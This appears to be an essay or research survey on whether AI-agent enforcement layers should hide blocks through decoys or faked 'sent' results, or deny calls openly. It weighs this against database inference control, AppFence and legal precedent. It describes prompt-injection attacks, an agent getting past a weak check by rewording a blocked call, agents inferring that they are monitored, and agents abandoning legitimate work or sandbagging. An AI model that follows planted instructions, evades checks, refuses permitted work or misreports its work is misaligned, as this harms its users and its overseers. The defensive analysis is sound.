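Security teams sometimes plant fake assets, such as a *canary credential*, which is a key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when someone uses it. Legitimate users should have no reason to touch it. Such a decoy is a kind of faked result and works only while the attacker believes it is real, so this argument does require hiding something from the agent.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys against agents that ran on small language models. The target was a mock records service, deliberately built with a debugging page that leaked the real access key. Ghifiardi first placed the decoys elsewhere on the service. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests.

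Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to where the leak had been and ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions with another small model:

| What the debugging page did | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returned "not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gave out a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented all the thefts. The decoy added no measurable protection, but it identified the attacking client, which let the service cut that client off. With only 20 sessions per condition, the true rate of theft in the two protected conditions could still be as high as about 16%.

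The deception was also brief. Once a client used the decoy key, the service openly refused its requests for 15 minutes. In a separate test on Google Cloud, a login to a decoy system triggered the same response. The first refusal came within 303 milliseconds of the login starting, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page, used the "leaked" decoy key instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse.

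*APEX* reduces this risk by using the contract to decide where decoys go. Suppose a note in the sales database contains a planted instruction to copy the report to an outside address. The finance manager's task doesn't need any address from that note, so APEX can replace the address with a random token before the agent reads it. If the agent tries to send an email to the token, it must have taken the recipient from the note. APEX blocks any call or final response that contains such a token.

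When APEX cannot place a decoy without affecting the authorised task, it adds none and relies on checking calls against the contract. It added no decoy in 32,043 of 38,518 decisions.

Across six benchmarks with 5,486 attack cases, APEX cut the rate of successful attacks to 0% on five and 0.56% on the sixth. Without a defence, the rates ranged from 17% to 86%. APEX planted 10,193 decoys and caught agents using 779 of them. The researchers traced no failed task to a decoy.

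They also switched the decoys off, and successful attacks rose from 0% to 6.45% on MCPTox and from 0.56% to 3.33% on SkillInject, which hides instructions in skill packages for agents, but stayed at 0% on ASB-OPI. So the hidden decoys did prevent some attacks, unlike in Ghifiardi's test. This is the best evidence for changing a result without telling the agent, but it supports changing only text that the task does not need, and the manager's email to the auditor is the task itself.

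### What a denial gives away

A denial can disclose part of what the policy protects. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to request an employee's salary record, and the layer blocks the request. If the layer returns "not permitted" for records that exist and "not found" for those that don't, the denial reveals to the agent that the record exists. A later email can pass this on without containing any data from the record.

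Chinaei (2026) named this leak in *Causality Laundering* and pointed out that tools that track data flow miss it, because the blocked call returned no data. One denial may reveal little, but a long series could show an attacker what a company protects. Chinaei also cites a study by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred from blocks alone that something was monitoring them.

Chinaei's remedy, a layer called ARM, still reports the denial to the agent. ARM records the session's calls, results and denials in a graph. Because a denial may have influenced the next call, ARM links the two, and it refuses any call that such a link reaches. In three hand-written attack scenarios, ARM blocked every attack, while a simpler check of whether each value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. ARM's check took less than a millisecond.

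The link is a crude guess about influence. It misses an agent that waits several steps before using what it learned, and it can flag a harmless call just because it comes next. Read literally, ARM's published algorithm would refuse any call that follows a denial, and because that refusal is itself a denial, it would refuse the next call too. A working version would presumably check only calls that send or change something, which are the calls covered by Chinaei's definition of a violation. Chinaei does not report a false alarm rate.

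A layer can often avoid the leak by giving the same denial whether or not the record exists. In Chinaei's test, the layer blocked a request to open a password file because the file's path was on a protected list, and it would have blocked the request even if the file had not existed. The denial therefore reveals something about the rule, but not whether the file exists.

Repeated denials can still reveal the rule. If the layer answers only "allowed" or "blocked", each answer gives an attacker at most one bit, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possible rules. Giving reasons reveals more per attempt. Limiting attempts limits what an attacker can learn. Chinaei's system allows at most 100 calls to any tool in a session.

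### Refusing without leaking

Database researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s. In *controlled query evaluation*, a program called a *censor* checks whether each new answer, combined with earlier ones, would let the user work out a secret. If it would, the censor either withholds the answer or gives a false one.

Biskup (2016), in *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution*, gives the example of a patient called Lisa who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The user already knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. The secret is that Lisa has both a low workload and high costs.

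The user first asks whether Lisa's arm is broken. The censor answers yes, which reveals the low workload but not the whole secret. The user then asks whether her leg is broken. A truthful yes would also reveal the high costs, so the censor refuses to answer.

If the censor refused only when the truth was dangerous, this refusal would expose the secret. A user who knows the policy and the censor's method would reason that "no" would have been harmless, so the answer must be "yes". The censor therefore has to refuse in both cases. Let L be the log of everything the user knows or has heard, φ the statement in question and ψ a secret. Unless the user already knows the answer, the censor refuses if, for some ψ,

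L ∪ {φ} ⊨ ψ or L ∪ {¬φ} ⊨ ψ

where ⊨ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The user now gets the same refusal whether or not Lisa's leg is broken, and learns nothing from it. The price is that a patient with a healthy leg gets a refusal too, although the truth would have done no harm.

Biskup and Weibert (2007), in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, define success in a way that resembles undetectability. For every secret, there must be another possible database that would have produced exactly the same answers but in which the secret is not true. The user may know that the censor refused to answer, but can never be sure that the secret is true.

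Refusal also has the advantage that every answer the user does receive is true, which Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, point out is important to a doctor choosing a medicine. They say its main disadvantage is that the user notices the refusal at once.

If the policy is secret, the censor can refuse less often, because a user who doesn't know which facts are secret can't work backwards from a refusal as a user who knows them could. In *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, Biskup (2000) found that, when users don't know what is secret, refusal protects the same secrets as lying and can give more useful answers. The result concerns database questions, not actions such as sending email, but it suggests that an operator who hides the rule has less need to hide the block.

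Biskup, Hartmann and colleagues (2010) show in *Efficient Inference Control for Open Relational Queries* how a secret can leak when the user knows the policy. A bank wants to hide that Smith is a customer. When a user asks for all accounts, the database leaves out Smith's row and returns only account 456, which belongs to Jones. When the user asks whether account 123 exists, the database truthfully says yes. A user who knows that the policy protects only Smith can now tell that account 123 is Smith's. The researchers proved that hiding the policy is enough to protect the secret in their setting.

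### Lies that must agree with each other

A censor that lies would tell the user that Lisa's leg is not broken and add that false statement to the log. If the user then asks whether her costs are high, the true answer would complete the secret, so the censor has to lie again. If the user repeats the question about the leg, the true answer would contradict the log. In logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including the secret, so the censor's rule makes it repeat the lie.

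Checking secrets one at a time is not enough. Suppose a policy protects two diagnoses, A and B, and the patient has only A. The user asks whether the patient has A or B. "Yes" alone reveals neither diagnosis, so the censor says yes. When the user then asks about A, the censor lies and says no. Together, the two answers imply B, which the policy also protects. If the user asks about B, "yes" confirms a protected diagnosis and "no" contradicts the earlier answers.

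To avoid this trap, the censor has to plan for all its secrets from the start. According to Biskup, it must lie whenever

L ∪ {true answer} ⊨ ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ ∨ … ∨ ψₙ

where ∨ means "or". In the example, the censor would already have answered "no" to the first question. Biskup also describes a combined censor, which lies when a lie is safe and refuses when neither answer is.

To keep its lies consistent, the system must store the policy, what each user knew at the start, and every answer it has given that user, true or false. It also needs a theorem prover to test each new answer against that log. Biskup and colleagues point out that the log keeps growing and that, for databases described in full first-order logic, no algorithm can decide every such test. They avoid both problems by restricting the questions users may ask and the secrets a policy may protect.

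A layer that gives agents false reports would have the same difficulties, and agents can also share information. If two agents work for the finance manager and exchange notes, the layer must treat them as a single user with one log.

### Android apps with false data

In 2011, Android users had to grant an app every permission it requested or go without the app. Hornyack, Han and colleagues built AppFence, a modified version of Android that gave users two more options (*These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For*, 2011).

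The first was to give the app substitute data. An app that requested contacts, messages or the calendar received an empty list, and one that requested the phone's location received fixed coordinates. AppFence calculated a false device identification number from the real number, the app's name and a secret value. Each app therefore received the same false number every time, but different apps received different numbers and could not use them to combine their records of a user. AppFence did not have to store the false numbers because it could recalculate them.

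The second option let the app read the real data but blocked it from sending that data off the phone. AppFence tracked private data as it moved through the app and dropped any outgoing message that contained it. It could do this covertly, by reporting to the app that the message had been sent, or overtly, by returning the errors that airplane mode would produce. The overt version revealed the failure but hid the reason, as "mail server unavailable" does in the auditor example.

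The researchers tested 50 popular apps that required many permissions and sent private data. A script operated each app for about three and a half minutes on average, and the researchers compared screenshots with and without AppFence. The table gives the number of apps by their most serious side effect.

| What AppFence did | None | Only adverts missing | Less functional | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
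| Substituted data | 28 | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| Blocked private data to any server, covertly | 16 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Blocked private data to any server, overtly | 16 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Blocked private data to advertising and analytics servers, either way | 45 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocked everything to those servers, covertly | 19 | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| Blocked everything to those servers, overtly | 18 | 26 | 1 | 5 |

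Thirty-three of the 50 apps would have run without side effects with whichever of substitution or blocking worked better for each. The other 17 had features that needed to send the private data, such as finding nearby shops or sharing contacts.

AppFence blocked apps' messages either covertly, by pretending they had been sent, or overtly, by reporting a failed connection. Hornyack and colleagues call the difference in whether apps kept working negligible. Some apps waited forever for a reply to a message that AppFence had covertly dropped. Another app treated the whole network as down after a connection to one advertising server failed, and stopped using it. An agent could likewise wait for a reply after a false "sent", or stop using a working network after a false report of a server fault. Both methods misled the app, so the study did not test an honest refusal.

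AppFence used simple false data because apps at the time did not check for it. Its designers warned that an app might recognise the false data, or discover that data had been blocked if its server reported what had arrived.

AppFence misled the app on behalf of the phone's owner, who could know about the substitution. But a layer that silently rewrites an agent's call misleads the agent, which then reports to the user.

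### The cost of keeping a false result consistent

AppFence could keep its false answers consistent cheaply because most of them were fixed values or empty lists. A faked action is harder to maintain. Let W be the real state of the mail system after the layer has dropped the auditor's email, and W′ the state it would be in if the email had gone out. To keep the agent from noticing, the layer must answer every later query q with

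q(W′) instead of q(W)

No mail server holds W′, so the layer has to work it out. The missing email has to appear in the sent folder, in a count of the day's messages, and in a search for the auditor's name. If the agent forwards the email to a colleague, the layer has to supply the contents of a message that the server never stored. Every such action changes W′ again. If the layer openly denies an action instead, it has no second state to maintain and can pass later queries straight to the tools.

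The manager can open the same mailbox and see W. Military databases have had a similar problem with deliberate falsehoods called *cover stories*. *Querying a Multilevel Database* (Cuppens, 1996) describes an employee called Dupont whose real salary, 20,000, is secret. Users with a lower clearance see 10,000. Users with a higher clearance can see both rows, so the database needs a way to indicate which one is correct.

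Cuppens proposes keeping as much of the lower-level data as is consistent with the secret data, but this does not always give a definite answer. In another example, the public part of a database lists Dupont as a professor and an engineer, and the secret part lists a third job, secret agent. Nobody in this database may have more than two jobs, so one of the public jobs must be false, but the database doesn't show which. A user with high clearance who asks whether Dupont is a professor gets the answer "maybe".

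Even a layer that invents nothing can fail to hide a single value from an agent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) reports 1,065 trials of a layer that removed protected email addresses from tool results. In four trials, the agent's final answer contained the exact address, which the agent had never received but had worked out from the person's name and the domain's usual address format. A censor that relies on a list of what the user already knows would have the same difficulty with a language model, because nobody can list everything the model has learned.

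The trials also exposed a leak through search results. The layer hid the address field, but the database still used that field to filter records, so the number of matches revealed information about the hidden addresses. Forbidding all filters on hidden fields would break legitimate rules that depend on them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* suggests less precise counts, a minimum group size and limits that take earlier queries into account, but tests none of them.

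## What hiding the change costs the user

When a user's query covers data they aren't allowed to see, a database can quietly narrow the query or refuse to answer it. Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004) studied this choice in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, and database researchers still use their names for the two approaches. In the *Truman model*, the database rewrites the query to reach only permitted data and does not tell the user. In the *non-Truman model*, the database either runs the query exactly as written or rejects it. The name alludes to the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives on a stage set and believes it is the real world.

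### The student who came top

Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues (2006), in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, give the example of Alice, a student who may see her own grades but nobody else's. She asks for the highest grade in one of her courses, Databases 101. Suppose that Alice got 78 and the best student got 95. A Truman database adds a condition to her query, so that what runs is something like this:

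`SELECT MAX(grade) FROM Grades WHERE course = 'Databases 101' AND student = 'Alice'`

Alice did not write the last condition and never sees it, so when the database returns 78, she may well conclude that she is the best in the class.

Kanza and colleagues describe the rewriting with the equation

Qₛ(D) = Q(Dᵤ)

where D is the whole database, Dᵤ is the part that the user may see, Q is the query as the user wrote it and Qₛ is the query that runs. The answer 78 is correct for Dᵤ, but Alice asked about D. A non-Truman database would reject her query and tell her so. It would still answer a query for her own highest grade, which needs nothing that she may not see.

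The non-Truman model needs a test for which queries are valid. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) summarises the one that Rizvi and colleagues proposed. The administrator defines *views*, the portions of the data that each user may read. A query is valid if some other query, written only in terms of those views, would give the same answer, either in every possible database or in every database that looks the same through the views as the real one. Two databases that look the same to Alice therefore always produce the same verdict on her query, so she learns nothing about the hidden data from a rejection. If a censor refuses only when the truth is dangerous, a refusal can reveal hidden data, as the example of Lisa's broken leg showed.

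### Three tests for a correct answer

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2007), in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*, set out three properties that a database with such restrictions should have:

- *Sound*: the answer may contain less than the unrestricted answer, but nothing that contradicts it.
- *Secure*: the answer depends only on data that the policy lets the user see.
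- *Maximum*: the answer contains as much as the other two properties allow.

The third property is there because a database that always returned nothing would be both sound and secure. Wang and colleagues accept that a real system may fall short of the maximum, but they insist on the other two. (Their "secure" is closer to what Ligatti and colleagues meant by a sound monitor. Their "sound" is about whether the user receives true answers.)

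In symbols, let S(D, Q) be the answer that the database would give with no policy, and A(D, P, Q) the answer it gives under policy P. Soundness requires

A(D, P, Q) ⊑ S(D, Q)

for every database, policy and query. The sign ⊑ means that each row on the left matches a row on the right, except that some cells may hold the word "unauthorized" in place of a value. Alice's 78 is secure, because it depends only on her own grades. It is not sound, because the unrestricted answer is 95.

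Silent rewriting can therefore break soundness while keeping every secret. It can also add wrong results to an answer, as well as leave out correct ones. Wang and colleagues examine a published system that blanks out forbidden cells, and ask it for all customers minus those aged 25 or over. The correct answer is Jack, who is 21. Nick is 34, but the policy hides his age, so the system fails to subtract him and returns both Nick and Jack. Any query that depends on something being absent carries this risk. If an agent asks which invoices have no matching payment and the layer has hidden some payments, the agent will report that customers who have paid still owe money.

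In variant (c) of the auditor example, the 310 rows the agent receives are sound because each is in the database, but the adjusted row count is not, because the true count is 350. If the layer returned only the rows and the agent counted them itself, the database's answer would pass the test, but the agent's report would still be wrong.

The criteria cover only reading. Applied literally to an action, soundness would approve a faked result. If a layer drops an email and returns "sent", its answer matches what the mail server would have returned with no policy in place. For actions, the reported result must be compared with what actually ran, so the truthfulness condition in the second section refers to the call that the monitor executed.

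Wang and colleagues' own method also rewrites queries, but it marks withheld values in the answer. They show that it can run on existing products such as Oracle's. They suggest that existing databases could use the blank value NULL as the mark, although a user may then be unable to tell a withheld value from a missing one.

### Why databases kept rewriting

By Byun's account, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong proposed the technique in 1974 as *query modification*. It had odd effects even then. Suppose Adam may see only employees in the toy department and asks for the average salary. Under one rule Stonebraker and Wong considered, the database gives him the average for the whole company. If he adds a condition that excludes nobody, such as names that come after "AAAAA" in the alphabet, he gets the average for the toy department. Byun calls such gaps between what users expect and what the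 system returns the major drawback of the Truman model.

Rewriting survived partly because it is easy. In Oracle's Virtual Private Database, an administrator writes one function that returns a condition, such as "owner = USER", and the database attaches it to every query on the table. Checking whether a query is valid, and refusing it if not, is much harder. Kanza and colleagues note that, with views, no algorithm can decide every case, and that the cases an algorithm can decide may take a very long time. A refusal would also be a nuisance to a user who asks for "all orders" but wants only their own, as is often the case. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2016) still sorts database mechanisms into those that rewrite queries and those that refuse them.

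These reasons are much weaker for the email to the auditor. The layer has already classified the call as forbidden by the policy before it chooses a response, so a refusal requires no further test. The layer also cannot narrow the request to something the manager probably meant, because an email to the compliance mailbox is not a narrower version of an email to the auditor.

### How the loss grows

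Suppose the finance manager asks the agent on Monday to email the auditor the third-quarter report, which is due Friday. If the layer openly blocks the email, the agent can tell the manager that afternoon. The manager can then ask compliance for an exception or send a version without the customer records, and the mistake wastes perhaps an hour.

If the agent reports that it sent the email, the manager has no reason to check and tells the chief financial officer that the audit is on schedule. The auditor sees a client who has missed a deadline. When the auditor writes the following week, the manager may first suspect the auditor's spam filter, because the agent's history still lists the email as sent. By then other people have made plans that depend on the agent's report. In variant (c) the auditor receives a report and may sign off accounts that are missing 40 sales without anyone finding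 out.

Some evidence suggests that people check less as they get used to a system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

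Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated reviewer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. The figures also concern permission requests, and users might treat reports of finished work differently. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some things closely. Reading closely can help with a permission request, which shows the dangerous command, but not with a false report of a sent email that looks the same as a true one.

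### When concealment would pay

A simple model can set this loss against the protection that concealment gives. It compares a layer that hides its blocks with a layer that denies calls openly, and considers only the occasions on which a rule fires. Let

- p be the share of firings that real attacks cause;
- B be the extra loss that concealment averts, compared with open denial, when the firing is a real attack;
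- C be the extra loss from a false report, again compared with open denial.

On average, concealment gains pB per firing and costs C. It pays when

pB > C, or equivalently B > C/p

Even if every firing were an attack, B would have to be larger than C.

To find p, let a be the share of tasks that someone attacks, d the share of attacks that the rule catches, and f the share of harmless tasks on which it fires by mistake. Then

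p = ad / (ad + (1 − a)f)

If 1% of 10,000 tasks are under attack and the rule catches 90% of the attacks, it fires on 90 of the 100 attacked tasks. If it also fires on 1.6% of the 9,900 harmless tasks, it raises about 158 false alarms. So p is 90/248, or about 36%, and B must exceed about 2.8 times C. Although the rule correctly ignores about 98% of harmless tasks, most of its firings are mistakes because harmless tasks are far more common than attacked ones.

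The model counts C for every firing because the agent gives a false report each time. Arguably, a false report about an attacker's email does the user little harm. If such reports do no harm, the condition becomes pB > (1 − p)C, which holds when B is more than about 1.8 times C.

### Where the false-alarm rate comes from

Of the three inputs, only the 1.6% was measured. It comes from *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), which tested agents that review their own plans before acting. When a review flagged a danger, the software stopped the run. Wang ran 50 harmless tasks on each of five models, and the software wrongly stopped 4 of the 250 runs. All four plans contained cautious wording, such as a step to verify the user's permission, which the review mistakenly flagged as a safety concern.

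The test produced only four false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%. The test also had a model judge plans, whereas the auditor example uses a fixed rule about calls. A fixed rule would not raise false alarms over cautious wording, but it might over other things, such as a test database full of invented customers.

The 90% is an assumption. Wang's own reviews caught only about 71% of attacks, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The 1% is also an assumption, and it matters more. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as in the illustration.

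| Change | p | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 2.8 × C |
| 0.1% of tasks attacked | 5% | 19 × C |
| 10% of tasks attacked | 86% | 1.2 × C |
| 71% of attacks caught | 31% | 3.2 × C |
| 0.4% false alarms | 69% | 1.4 × C |
| 3.6% false alarms | 20% | 5.0 × C |
| 29.3% false alarms | 3% | 33 × C |

The last row uses a much worse false-alarm rate, which *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) quotes from another study. Formal monitors in that study caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

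False-alarm rates are hard to compare because some researchers count tasks and others count calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rate of 0.4% for 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. That is a quarter of the 1.6% per-task rate, but a task usually contains several calls. If mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1.6% for a task with four calls and about 8% for a task with 20. At 8%, p falls to about 10%, and B must exceed roughly 10 times C.

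A rule sometimes fires as intended on an honest request, as it did when the finance manager asked for something that company policy forbids. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents against manipulative customers, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Without a defence, agents broke policy in an average of 2.8% of conversations with honest customers. If a rule fired on that share of harmless tasks in addition to its false alarms, p would be about 17%, and B would have to exceed 5.9 times C. One defence in the same benchmark blocked up to 5.9% of the calls that would have changed something for an honest customer, and some of those blocks were correct.

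When someone breaks a rule in good faith, there is no attacker to mislead, so hiding the change only stops the manager from learning that the rule exists and asking for an exception.

### What B and C depend on

B is hard to measure, but it can be split into two factors. Let L be the damage from a successful attack, and r the extra chance that the attack succeeds because the agent or the attacker learned of the block. Then B = rL, and concealment pays when

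L > C/(pr)

If we also assume that r is 10%, then with p at 36%, L must exceed about 28 times C. If a false report costs the company $2,000, the attack would have to threaten more than about $55,000 in damage. The theft of a customer database might well cost that much, so under this model concealment could be worthwhile there, but not for most everyday rules, such as a limit on attachment size.

An open layer can also reduce r. When Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks a call, it tells the agent why and lets it try something else. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user, which limits what an attacker can gain by retrying. If this reduced r to 2%, concealment would be worthwhile only if the damage exceeded about $276,000. A layer that returns only "blocked by policy", without revealing the rule, may reduce r further. B should count only what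 hiding the block adds beyond the best open design.

C includes the layer's own mistakes. Anthropic writes that returning the denial to the agent is what "makes false positives survivable", because the agent then needs only a single retry after a wrong block and usually finds another way. If the layer returns "sent" instead, the agent does not retry. The user doesn't complain at first either, and any later complaint looks like a fault in the mail system. An operator who conceals blocks therefore loses the most obvious source of information about false alarms and can no longer estimate p.

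Open denial also has drawbacks. An agent that learns of a limit may give up too easily. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave a coding agent written rules drawn from earlier failures and tested it on tasks that each contained one step designed to cause trouble. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. But in 58 of 300 runs, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work that it could have finished safely, which it never did without the rules. These rules were instructions to the model and did not block any calls, so the study is only weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a denial. It does suggest that an operator should count abandoned work as a drawback of openness, which makes C smaller. Users can usually notice abandoned work, unlike a false "sent".

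The model also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The company gains B because it keeps its records, while the manager, the auditor or a customer bears much of C without being asked. A company might reasonably accept this trade-off for itself and still owe something to the people who act on its agent's reports.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both address work that a model leaves undone. Anthropic's is called a constitution. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It should not engage in "deceptively sandbagging its response", which means giving a worse answer on purpose while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude may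 keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it should be open that it isn't helping.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) similarly says that a model that declines all or part of a task should say so, and should not hand over a watered-down result or pretend to have followed the instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so that it does not drift unnoticed.

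Both companies thus let the model hide why it did not do something, but not the fact that it did not do it. Of the possible answers to the agent in the previous section, this rule permits "blocked by policy" but not "sent".

But the rules apply to the model, not to the enforcement layer. OpenAI writes that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", and lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the other parts. It adds that a model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and covers its general-access models. An agent that passes on a faked "sent" confirmation complies with both documents, because it has done its best and reported everything it saw. The user still receives incomplete work with an assurance that it is complete, which both documents tell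 the model to avoid.

OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives, to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. The promise does not mention tool results or cover what other companies build with OpenAI's models.

There is a case for exempting the layer from such rules, since a security system is not a conversation partner and a bank that freezes a suspicious payment may have good reason to keep quiet about it. But Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, also says that Claude should tell users what it cannot help with even if the operator would prefer otherwise. An operator cannot properly instruct Claude to tell the manager that a blocked email went out, but faking the result makes Claude say so without the instruction. If the rule is meant to protect the user, the operator's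 choice of method makes little difference to the user.

### Who answers for a false statement

Courts have said little about agents that report actions, but a small Canadian case concerns a company's responsibility for the information its software gives customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, ruled in February 2024 on advice from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, passengers could book at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused the reduced fare because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

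Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

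The tribunal asked whether the company had been careful and whether the customer had reasonably relied on the answer, so it did not need to decide whether the chatbot was sincere. Under that test, an agent's good faith would not help the operator who gave it a false result. Suppose an airline's enforcement layer drops a customer's refund claim but returns "submitted", and the airline's agent then tells the customer that the claim has been submitted. The airline could hardly say it had taken care to be accurate, because it had set up the layer to give that answer. It might argue that it was defending itself against fraud, a justification that Air Canada did not have.

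The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information about a policy, not a false report of an action. It also fits the finance manager's case poorly, because the manager works for the company that runs the layer. A claim like Moffatt's would more likely come from someone outside the company, such as a customer whose refund never reached the airline's staff.

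## Giving the user a true report

Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2008), also known as RFC 5321, is the internet standard for sending email. It makes a receiving server that has confirmed it accepts a message responsible for "either delivering the message or properly reporting the failure to do so". The server can instead refuse the message, which notifies the sending side that it has not gone through.

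As an exception, the standard allows servers to drop hostile mail without telling the sender, but it calls the practice "extremely dangerous" and limits it to cases where there is "very high confidence that the messages are seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate". Senders of such mail often forge the return address, so a failure notice might only bother a stranger.

An enforcement layer that drops the auditor's email and returns "sent" has accepted the message without taking on the duty. The exception fits this case poorly because it requires very high confidence, and attacks caused only about 36% of the rule's firings in the previous section's illustration. The layer can also identify whose task the agent is doing, so a failure notice would go to the finance manager rather than a stranger.

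Several ways of enforcing the policy still give the manager a true report, but they differ in what the agent, the manager and a possible attacker learn.

### Blocking the email and giving the reason

The simplest way to give the user a true report is to tell the agent which rule blocked its action. Suppose a manager asks an agent to email a report to an outside auditor, and the system blocks the email and returns "Blocked: no outside email after reading customer records". The agent can then tell the manager that the auditor doesn't have the report, and why. But an attacker who controls the agent through a planted instruction also learns the rule.

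Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested whether explaining a denial helps the agent. Their system, LeanGuard, checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They ran five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, with simulated customers. In one condition, the agent received only a notice that the call had not run. In another, the notice also named the broken rule and included a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

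| | No guard | Denial only | Denial with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | None | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later carried out within the rules | None | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents that received a reason for a denial wasted fewer calls and more often met the missing requirement. The improvement in meeting the requirement is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but the difference in completed tasks between the two kinds of denial could be (p = 0.13). The study did not measure what the agents told customers about the denials.

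Even when given a reason for the block, agents salvaged fewer than one in ten blocked actions. The auditor's email would probably stay blocked, because once the agent has read customer records, the rule forbids every outside email for the rest of the session, even one with those records removed. A helpful denial would include the manager's remaining options, such as asking compliance for an exception or starting a new session that avoids the records.

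In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) counted how often agents repeat a call after a warning. They had seven models follow set procedures. When a call broke a rule, the software blocked it and returned a warning. If the model's next call was identical, the software treated it as a deliberate override and let it run.

| Rule broken | Warnings | Identical call repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong branch of the procedure | 1,213 | 0.16% |
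| Wrong arguments | 61,111 | 4.08% |
| Wrong order | 62,811 | 1.08% |
| Wrong number of calls | 10,088 | 0.50% |

The low rates make the agents look more obedient than they were, because an agent that changed one argument and tried again counted as heeding the warning. The software issued about 135,000 warnings in 2,520 runs, or roughly 54 per run, although one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, caused about 70% of them. The override would also be unacceptable for a confidentiality rule, because the agent could send the auditor's email by repeating the request.

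A modified second attempt can succeed if the rule is weak. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that checks who authorised an action and where its data came from. In one test, a file contained a forged approval for permanently deleting emails. AGATE blocked a call because it contained text copied from an untrusted source. The agent then reworded the arguments, and its request to a simulated deletion tool went through. The check was weak because it looked for copied text. A sound rule would have stopped the second call too, whatever the agent had learned from the first.

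Strong protection is possible even when the agent sees the reasons. In a separate test of LeanGuard with reasons switched on, the success rate of attacks that gave the agent malicious instructions directly fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the policy in that test also forbade almost every call that would change something, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecoms tasks rarely needed such calls, so completion of the harmless ones hardly changed, while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The researchers did not run this test without reasons, so it can't show whether the reasons helped any attacker.

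### Blocking the email without giving the reason

If the layer returns only "Blocked by policy", the agent can still truthfully report that the email has not gone out, but the manager has to ask someone else why. An attacker learns that this call is forbidden, but has to work out the rule from repeated attempts.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a design of this kind in *StepGuard*. StepGuard is a small language model that reviews each call before it runs. When it blocks a call, the agent receives a prompt to reconsider but doesn't see StepGuard's reasoning.

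| Benchmark | Attack success or harm score, without and with StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 → 1.2 | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2 → 9.3 | 73.3% → 66.7% |
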